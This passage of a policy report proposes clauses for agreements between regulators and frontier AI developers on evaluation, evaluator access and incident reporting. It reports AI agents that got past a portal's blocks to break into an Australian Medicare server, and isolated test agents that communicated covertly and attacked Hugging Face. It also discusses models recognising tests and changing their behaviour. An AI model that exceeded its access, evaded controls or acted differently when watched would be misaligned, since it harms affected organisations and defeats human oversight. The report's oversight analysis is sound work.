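| Boeing | Not public | An accident in January 2024, at least in part | New agreement, May 2025 | At least 16 months |

Frontier developers now release new models every few months. Even the delay in Microsoft's case would span several generations of models, and the model that caused the breach might no longer be on sale when the regulator imposed the fine. A fine could still deter the next breach, but it would not reduce the danger in the meantime. An AI agreement therefore needs measures that take effect within days, such as a pause on release, before the parties argue about penalties.

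The reversed burden of proof is harder to transfer to AI. It works for Veloxis because most of its duties are easy to document, such as hiring a reviewer or filing a report, and because its reviewer can check transactions against established federal rules. AI evaluators have no comparable rules, and their results depend heavily on how much effort they put into testing. A regulator could fairly require a developer to prove that it delivered its results by the deadline. But if developers had to prove that their models were safe, the regulator could penalise almost any developer it chose, because nobody has agreed what would count as proof.

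Exclusion is also difficult to copy for AI developers. Hospitals depend on Medicare, but the largest AI developers earn most of their money from private customers and could survive losing federal contracts. The threat of export controls on Anthropic's models was closer to exclusion in its effect but, unlike the health agreements, it included no agreed steps or hearing.

Most of these companies negotiated because they already faced a prosecution, a fraud claim or a blocked merger. An AI developer that faces none of these has much less reason to accept daily penalties and surprise inspections. Regulators will have the most bargaining power just after an incident, while an investigation is still open.

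## What must be tested, and what access do evaluators need?

Clause 1 of the model agreement requires the developer to run "every evaluation in Schedule A", so the clause is only as good as the tests listed there. Even if the tests are good, a developer could run them on the wrong version of a model, or after the harm has happened. And unless an outsider can repeat the tests, the agency has to take the developer's word for the results.

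### Which risks, and how much effort?

A schedule that covered every possible harm would waste evaluators' time on minor ones. The EU's Code of Practice names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. US government testing is narrower. CAISI concentrates on national security. The White House described Executive Order 14409, the voluntary scheme of June 2026, as a way for developers to share "cutting-edge cyber models" (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026).

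A cyber test normally measures whether a person could use a model to break into a computer, not whether the model would do so unasked, as happened in the summer of 2026. An agreement therefore needs a separate entry for loss of control. It should probably have one for AI research too, because a model that helps build its successor faster leaves less time to test that successor.

The schedule must also specify how much effort the evaluator must put into testing. The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested early versions of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes a passage saying that the centre still needed to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task) before anyone could reliably judge the model's dangerous abilities. The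 centre had done neither when OpenAI released the model.

Minimum hours and computing power would prevent a repeat, but both figures would soon be too low. The schedule could set a longer-lasting standard by requiring evaluators to try at least as hard as the most capable attacker they are worried about, who would certainly fine-tune a stolen model. Evaluators should also report whether scores were still rising when they stopped testing. If so, the result is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

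### When to test

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development, according to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) by Apollo Research, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. When California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, he described the attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet examined that figure.

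A duty that starts at public release also misses models that only the developer's staff use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much Anthropic's own models were speeding up its research. The speedup came from unreleased models that finished training between July and October, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains. In informal polls, staff using the best of these models estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That figure is unreliable, both because the polls were informal and because METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as a year earlier. But a duty to test before public release would not have covered any of these models while they were speeding up Anthropic's research.

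Clause 1 deals with part of this problem because it counts use by staff as release. It would still miss the escapes, because the developers thought their test environments were closed. The triggers below would cover more of a model's development and use. The first has a precedent in Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, which in 2023 committed the company to testing after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and every three months.

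| Trigger | What to test |
|---|---|
| Every fourfold increase in training computation, and every three months | The current version, with a short automatic set of tests |
| Before a model in training or testing gets tools that could reach live systems | The test environment, with a red team trying to get out |
| Before staff start using the model | The model, with the full set of tests |
| Before public release | Any changes to the model since then, and the safeguards as customers will meet them |
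| After release, when an update has a large enough effect | Whatever the update affects |

A half-trained model often performs badly until it has been through post-training, so evaluators testing a model during training should first give it a little post-training. Otherwise, a low score will mean very little. These tests should also be quick. Only the full set of tests, run before staff use the model, needs to delay it for weeks.

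Updates are hard to define because developers change their models constantly and choose the version numbers themselves. An agreement should therefore define an update by its effect. The parties could agree, for instance, that a change counts as an update if it raises the model's score on any test by more than a set margin, gives the model new tools or loosens a safeguard.

### When has a model crossed a threshold?

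A threshold is a test result that brings a new duty into effect, such as stronger safeguards. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how hard it is to write one. The public version said that AI had greatly sped up Anthropic's research but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up, but Anthropic added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

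In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' longer study, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

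The Indian Express reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A threshold of twice the earlier rate lies well inside that range, so better arithmetic would not settle whether growth has crossed it, and an agreement has to specify which number to use.

A developer with a central estimate of 1.97 can carry on as before if that estimate counts, but the duty starts earlier if the upper end of the range counts. Using the upper end also gives the developer a reason to provide evaluators with good data, since better data usually narrows the range. It produces more false alarms, which seem tolerable if crossing a threshold leads to further tests and stronger safeguards, but not if it leads straight to a penalty. The evaluator should do the calculation, and the developer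 could take any disagreement to the panel in clause 5.

### What each level of access reveals

| Access | What an evaluator can find | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, like a customer's | What the public can get from the model | The developer sees the questions and can prepare for them |
| Versions with few or no safeguards | What the model could do for a thief or a successful jailbreaker | Someone steals the evaluator's login |
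| Internal reasoning and logs | Whether the model plans to cheat, recognises tests or has already misbehaved | Trade secrets or personal data leak |
| Weights | Abilities that appear only after fine-tuning, and signs of deception inside the model | Someone steals the whole model |

An evaluator who can only query a model often cannot tell whether it refuses a dangerous request because of its safeguards or because it lacks the knowledge to answer. Testing a version without safeguards makes this much clearer, but sharing that version is dangerous. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its public-facing systems. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. The theft of a key to a model without safeguards would have been much more serious, which is a good reason for evaluators to work on the developer's premises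 and hardware.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers usually show customers only a summary. The full text, called the chain of thought, can show that a model has recognised a test. Earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI showed that this recognition can change the model's behaviour (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). Logs of ordinary work inside the company are probably better evidence than test results, because the model has less reason to suspect a test during that work.

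The difficulty with logs is their volume. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack over six days on OpenAI's premises. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

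A developer can let evaluators fine-tune a model or study its weights on the developer's own machines, without giving them a copy of the weights. Handing over a copy would be more convenient but much riskier, so an agreement should rarely require it.

Documents are a cheaper source of evidence. In February 2026, while reviewing an earlier risk report, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, saw a draft internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The figure of 1.97 also came from a document. An agency that could afford nothing else should still insist on reading the developer's internal risk reports in full.

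Evaluators also need to talk to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said employees "help you find your blind spots" (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In other industries, employees exposed several breaches that official reviewers missed, so an agreement should let evaluators interview anyone in private.

### Computing power, secrecy and the right to publish

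The developer should supply the computing power for the tests, since only it has the machines. The agreement should state the amount. Anthropic promised a "significant" amount in June, but that wording would let the company limit computing power for an evaluator whose early results looked bad.

Evaluators will learn valuable secrets, including some that could move share prices. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was studying its unreleased models. An agreement should ban evaluators from passing on what they learn and from trading shares in the developer or its competitors. Evaluators also need legal protection, because doing their job well means trying to make a model do forbidden things and to get past security controls, which may break the developer's terms of use and possibly laws against hacking. Signatories of the EU's code promise not to retaliate legally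 against independent evaluators who act in good faith and follow agreed rules on disclosure. An agreement with a US agency could include the same promise.

The right to publish is more contentious. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its study of AI research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). His second reason is a real safety concern, but it supports the same secrecy that serves Anthropic's commercial interests. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. It could also report its view that Anthropic's public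 risk report "overall understates" the acceleration in AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A delay makes sense for a jailbreak that criminals could copy, but less sense for a finding that the company ignored its own rules, because publishing that finding would not help anyone exploit it. Regardless of what the public can read, the agency should get the evaluator's full report on the same day as the developer.

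### What existing arrangements provide

| Arrangement | Who evaluates | Access and time | Can a public body compel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | US government | Before and after release, often with fewer safeguards; no published minimum time | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | US government | Up to 30 days before release | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators whom the developer appoints | "Adequate" access and time; 20 working days is the code's example | No, as a pledge |
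| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission or its experts | Any appropriate technical means, including source code, by a date the Commission sets | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Outside auditors | Audits from 2028 | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff | Most internal systems, from October 2026 | No |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six Apollo staff | Selected models and records for four months | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff whom OpenAI approves | A few models and their records for six weeks from December 2026 | No |

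CAISI has good access and classified facilities. Experts from across government can join its tests, according to NIST. But *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) noted that the full texts of the original 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were not public. The announcement also did not specify which results would require action or what would happen if a developer ignored them. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, but its public account of the new versions does not answer these questions either.

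The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 are a limit on the government, not a minimum period for evaluators, and O'Brien reports that some in the industry had expected a longer period. The director of the National Security Agency leads the process for deciding which models qualify. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute told O'Brien that so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the scheme against companies it is fighting, such as Anthropic. A written threshold would reduce that risk and stop developers from deciding for themselves that their new models don't qualify.

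Thirty days is enough to run prepared tests but too short for an investigation like METR's at Anthropic, which took about 11 weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people and 15 staff interviews, all for one group of questions. An agreement should therefore require a fixed set of tests before each release and, separately, give evaluators continuous access for longer investigations that don't delay any particular model's release.

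Article 92 of the AI Act gives a public body the strongest rights in the table. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, either to check compliance when documents are not enough or to investigate a systemic risk. A developer that refuses access risks a fine. But this power is for investigating particular cases, not for routine inspections. No evaluation under Article 92 was publicly known by 4 December 2026.

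The EU's code requires routine outside evaluation unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluators. Illinois will require audits without these exceptions from 2028, but how useful they are will depend on whether auditors can run their own tests or only check that the developer followed its framework. Several generations of models will come out before 2028, and an agreement signed in 2027 could take effect sooner.

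### Embedded evaluators since September

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Neither promise is binding, but both companies have since done enough for their approaches to be compared.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six staff from METR, an outside evaluator, had company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest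 of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

McCandlish explained that METR's November findings came from separate work that began before this programme. The findings still show what deep access can produce.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November and named four outside assessors. Apollo will check, among other things, whether training gave models a reason to undermine their developers and whether those models have tried to do so during internal use. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

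These are useful questions, but the access falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage the people an evaluator most needs to hear from.

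Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz seems right that people should welcome the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but also say plainly that it does not meet the pledge.

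Transluce accepted what may be the most damaging restriction. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. Its unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. No public body is listed as a recipient, so a serious finding about an internal model could stay within OpenAI and Transluce.

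### Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

Under the White House accord, each company picks its own auditor. Avani Desai argues that because the accord does not define independence or specify who is qualified, two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Desai's firm sells AI audits and would probably gain business from the accreditation she recommends, but her argument is sound. A firm that helped design a developer's controls should not assess them, and readers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a general endorsement.

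Payment creates a similar problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting company, directly for its evaluation work, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's own standard, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators should hold no shares in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may well meet that standard because of its size and still have a strong interest in keeping Anthropic happy.

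METR takes no payment from developers, though it accepts free use of their models. Donors fund it, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in commitments over six months. But a public agency can't rely on donations to fund a permanent duty. METR still depends on developers for access, and a developer that disliked its findings could invite another evaluator next time. Donors may also have strong views on AI, which a developer could fairly ask about.

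The health agreements described earlier let the company choose its reviewer and let the government reject the choice. That works where many competent firms compete. Frontier evaluation has few, and the best ones have already worked with the developers, so a ban on all past contact would leave almost nobody. It would be better for the agency to choose from a public list, with full disclosure of past work and a waiting period before an evaluator can take a job with a developer it has assessed. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed something similar, with private bodies certifying developers under the supervision of the state Attorney General. A new clause could read:

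> **Clause 6.** The Agency shall choose the Evaluator from a public list, after hearing any objection from the Developer about security or conflicts of interest. The Developer shall pay the Evaluator's fees in advance to an independent trustee, and may not withhold them because of the Evaluator's findings.

The trustee prevents the developer from threatening to withhold the fee, and avoids the rule that US agencies must generally turn over money they receive to the Treasury. A developer could not choose a friendly evaluator, but could still object to one with ties to a competitor.

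### What if the evaluator runs out of time?

Evaluators will often run out of time. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and compared METR's team with the much larger teams of examiners inside big banks (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects a small team to spend most of its capacity just keeping up with documents. Krell has a commercial interest in security work, but the Hugging Face investigation supports his view.

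The agreement has to cover what happens if testing is unfinished when the testing period ends. If the developer can release the model anyway, it gains by giving access late and answering questions slowly. If it must wait until the evaluator has finished, a slow or overcautious evaluator can keep a harmless model off the market for months. A better rule would penalize whichever side caused the delay.

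> **Clause 7.** The 30 days in clause 1 shall not start until the Evaluator confirms in writing that it has the access listed in Schedule C. The Evaluator may extend the period once, by up to 15 days. The Developer may then release the model, but shall apply the safeguards for a crossed threshold to every risk that the Evaluator has not finished testing.

A developer that delays access now delays its own release. An evaluator can delay the release by at most 15 extra days, and extra safeguards still protect the public against risks that have not been fully tested. The developer could remove these safeguards as soon as the remaining tests found no problems, which would give it a reason to help the evaluator finish.

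This rule works only if safeguards exist for the untested risk. Strong filters can block most questions about biological weapons, but no customer-facing filter helps much against a model that might act against its own developer. If the test for loss of control is unfinished, the model should stay in its closed environment. The agency would then need enough evaluators to finish that test first, and it should not sign agreements with more developers than its staff can cover.

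## Which failures must be reported, and how fast?

Outside evaluators see only a small part of what a developer's models do. When OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, OpenAI held the logs, and at least one victim noticed nothing. An agency will often hear of such a failure from the developer or not at all, so a reporting clause has to define:

1. which events count as failures
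2. when the reporting clock starts
3. who receives the report
4. what the first report must contain and what can wait
5. how the agreement protects people who report

Anthropic's promise in June 2026 to notify the US government "quickly" of significant jailbreaks leaves nearly all of this open.

### Four kinds of failure

The most obvious failure is harm a model has already caused, such as a death or a power cut. A model may also do something unauthorised that causes no known harm, such as opening files it has no permission to read. Somebody may find a way past a safeguard, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. A test may also reveal a danger, such as a model's ability to help make a biological weapon. A bad test result leaves the most time to act, although it is the least alarming of these failures.

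Existing rules focus on harm. The table compares California's SB 53 (as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), New York's RAISE Act (with definitions from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*), and the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice.

| Failure | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done | Harm from a "catastrophic risk", or a death or injury caused by theft of the weights or loss of control | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
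| Unauthorised action, no known harm | Only if the model deceives its developer to get round controls and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | A serious cybersecurity breach |
| Breakable safeguard | No | Not by itself |
| Bad test result | Not as an incident, though developers must summarise their risk assessments | Not as an incident, though it belongs in the developer's risk report |

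The two states use the same very narrow definition of a reportable incident. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under this definition until somebody was hurt.

California's legislators deliberately narrowed what developers must report. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), lists changes made to meet opponents' concerns, including one that limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Developers avoided having to file many minor reports, but the state lost most of its early warnings. Singer and colleagues conclude that California will need to ensure the government receives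 enough information on serious incidents.

The EU's code covers much more, but its requirement to report cyberattacks may not be legally binding. The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) distinguishes this duty from the rules for high-risk systems. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, and its list of harms does not mention cybersecurity breaches. The code adds them, but also provides that the Act's definitions prevail in a conflict. A developer could therefore argue that reporting a breach that causes none of the listed harms is a voluntary commitment rather than a legal duty.

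### The clocks

The deadlines below come from SB 53, from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
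| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that it happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe so | Becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Recipient | State Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority in urgent cases | An office in the Department of Financial Services; police or another suitable authority in urgent cases | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
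| First report | Date, short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use | The same | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, the model and its role, the response, and advice to authorities |
| Later reports | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks until resolved; a final report within 60 days of resolution |

New York has the shortest deadline for most incidents, and its starting point is harder to manipulate. Under California's wording, a developer might argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until its investigation ends. The Veloxis agreement has the same weakness. New York's reporting period can start earlier, once the developer has facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. The code also covers cases where a developer only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm.

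The code has stronger rules on follow-up reports than California or New York. A developer can leave the root cause out of its first report and note what it doesn't yet know, but it must keep updating the AI Office and eventually explain the cause. In California and New York, a developer "may" amend its report, so the state could receive one paragraph about a serious incident and never learn why it happened.

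A standard form helps people who must report quickly. The European Commission has published a template for incidents involving systemic-risk models, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. California has a confidential online portal that the public can also use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

### The Medicare breach

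On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, so it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. After the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, according to emails quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

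By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that it had taken until then for "any notification at all", as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

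The breach probably did not have to be reported under SB 53, the only one of the two state laws then in force. Nobody died, no weights were stolen, and the agent bypassed the Australian portal's controls but is not known to have tried to deceive OpenAI. RAISE defines reportable incidents the same way, so its 72-hour deadline probably would not have applied either.

It is less clear whether the EU's code would require a report. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, which suggests that the breach was not "serious". But the code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, and under its glossary such lists are the minimum that a term covers. On that reading, the five-day deadline would have applied if the AI Act covered an unreleased model attacking a server in Australia. It probably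 does not, so the code is useful here only as a comparison.

If the breach had qualified under all three sets of rules and OpenAI had learned of it on 12 August, its report would have been due on 15 August in New York, 17 August under the code and 27 August in California. The email of 10 September would have been 26, 24 and 14 days late, respectively.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts". He now thinks it is better to notify people early, with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A short first report followed by updates would have removed most of the reason to wait.

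But a shorter deadline would have removed less than half of the delay. Of the 84 days between the breach and the email, about 55 passed before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done. If OpenAI had reported right at New York's deadline, Australia would still have waited about 58 days. Every deadline in the table starts when the developer learns of the failure, so it doesn't start while the failure goes unnoticed in unread logs.

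The choice of recipient caused more delay. OpenAI wrote to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, describing a "security vulnerability". The agency's staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Services Australia was the victim, not a regulator. An agreement should require the developer to tell both the victim and the regulator, and require the regulator to acknowledge the report so that the developer knows somebody has read it.

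### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

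This incident has a better chance of qualifying under the state definition. It caused no known death or injury, and no public evidence suggests damage near $1 billion. But the agents communicated when OpenAI thought they were isolated, which could count as using deception to subvert their developer's controls. The laws exclude deception during a test designed to produce it, but OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking, so the exclusion probably would not apply. The state would still have to show, against plausible counterarguments, that the agents used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI and that their behaviour demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

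The attack much more clearly counts as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's code. The main doubt is again whether the AI Act covers a model still in testing.

| | Medicare | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 18 June | 11–13 July |
| OpenAI learned of its role | By 12 August | 20 July |
| Qualifies under the state definition? | Probably not | Arguable |
| Qualifies under the EU code's definition? | Arguable | Yes |
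| RAISE deadline, if it had applied | 15 August | 23 July |
| EU code deadline, if it had applied | 17 August | 25 July |
| SB 53 deadline, if the incident qualified | 27 August | 4 August |
| Would OpenAI have met the deadlines? | No | Unclear, since the date of its first report to a regulator does not appear to be public |

The reporting clocks in the Hugging Face case might have started before 20 July. Under New York's rule, the start would depend on when OpenAI had enough facts to reasonably believe an incident had occurred, and the public disclosure on 16 July gave it a reason to check its own test. If an engineer had matched the attack to OpenAI's logs on 17 July, the 72 hours would have ended on 20 July, the day the company reached its conclusion. An agreement should therefore start the clock when any employee or contractor has reasonable grounds for suspicion, even if the company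 has not yet reached an official view.

### Protecting people who report

A company's report depends on an employee raising the problem, and that employee may fear for their job. SB 53 protects an employee who tells the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

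The protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. An engineer who works on something else and sees a strange log would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report a suspected breach of the law. A harmless but alarming failure might not break any law, so reporting it might not be protected. The protection also leaves out outside evaluators, who are not employees, and contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill although developers use many of them.

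In California, the definition of an incident is slightly wider for whistleblowers than for companies because it includes theft of model weights that damages property. Some events therefore count as incidents when an employee reports them, even though the employer is not required to report them.

New York's legislators dropped the whistleblower protection in earlier drafts of their law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In Europe, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter thought existing whistleblower protection was too limited and asked for a dedicated, anonymous channel for reporting to the AI Office. The office opened one in November 2025.

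An agreement can fill these gaps for the developer that signs it. It should let anyone who works on or tests the developer's models, whatever their job or employer, contact the agency directly, and it should override any confidentiality promise that would stop them. OpenAI's limits on Apollo's contact with employees would then not apply to conversations with the agency.

### Would penalties stop developers from looking?

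The main objection to mandatory reporting is that it could make developers search less for failures. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it reviewed old runs after the Hugging Face attack, and Kwon agreed that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). It covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, and OpenAI has notified over 100 organisations. The disclosures also led to a parliamentary inquiry and a lot of bad publicity, so a competitor might decide it is better off not looking.

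Anthropic told the same inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites. That is good news if Anthropic searched as thoroughly as OpenAI did, but outsiders can't easily check whether it did.

The objection is strong against a rule that punishes failures themselves, but weaker against one that punishes late reports and spares early ones. Aviation has tried the second approach for decades. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation workers in the United States. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA receives the reports because pilots were reluctant to confess to the FAA, which could take their licence.

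Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2001 it made failing to report an aviation incident an offence, but protected people who reported within 72 hours, except in cases such as accidents, sabotage or drunkenness. Reports from controllers at Naviair, the Danish air traffic service, rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Incidents are very unlikely to have increased that much, so most of the extra reports must have described the kinds of incident that had previously gone unreported. Denmark introduced the duty, the protection and strict confidentiality together, so the figures do not show how much each contributed. They also do not show whether safety improved.

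Legal protection for prompt reporting should not cover a company that lets the danger continue. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA, under a voluntary disclosure programme, that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It kept flying them for about a week with an FAA supervisor's knowledge. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million penalty the next year, after the case had become a scandal, and later settled for $7.5 million.

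Copying aviation's anonymity would be difficult. NASA can remove a pilot's name from a report without losing much useful information, but there are so few frontier developers that a description of the model would usually identify the company. Even if an agency promises not to impose its own penalties, it can't stop a victim from suing or another government from investigating, so a developer will still have some reason not to look for failures.

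An agreement therefore has to require the search as well as the report. The clauses below continue the model agreement, again with illustrative numbers.

> **Clause 8.** The Developer must report each Failure in Schedule D to the Agency, and to any organisation whose systems or data the Failure has affected, within the time stated in that Schedule. That time starts when any employee or contractor has reasonable grounds to suspect the Failure. The Agency must acknowledge the report within 24 hours.

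> **Clause 9.** The Developer shall screen the logs of every agent run for unauthorised actions within 14 days, using a method the Evaluator has approved. If the Developer does not, the time for reporting any Failure in that run starts on the fifteenth day.

> **Clause 10.** The Agency shall not seek a penalty for a Failure that the Developer reports on time, unless the Developer caused it deliberately or did not promptly stop the harmful activity. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This clause does not excuse a late or false report, or a missed repair.

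Schedule D could require developers to report serious harm or an ongoing intrusion within 24 hours, an unauthorised action that has ended within 72 hours, a broken safeguard within five days, and a test result that crosses a threshold within ten days. The requirement for broken safeguards needs a minimum severity, because people constantly find minor jailbreaks and the agency would otherwise receive more reports than it could handle. The jailbreak scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies could be used to set that minimum.

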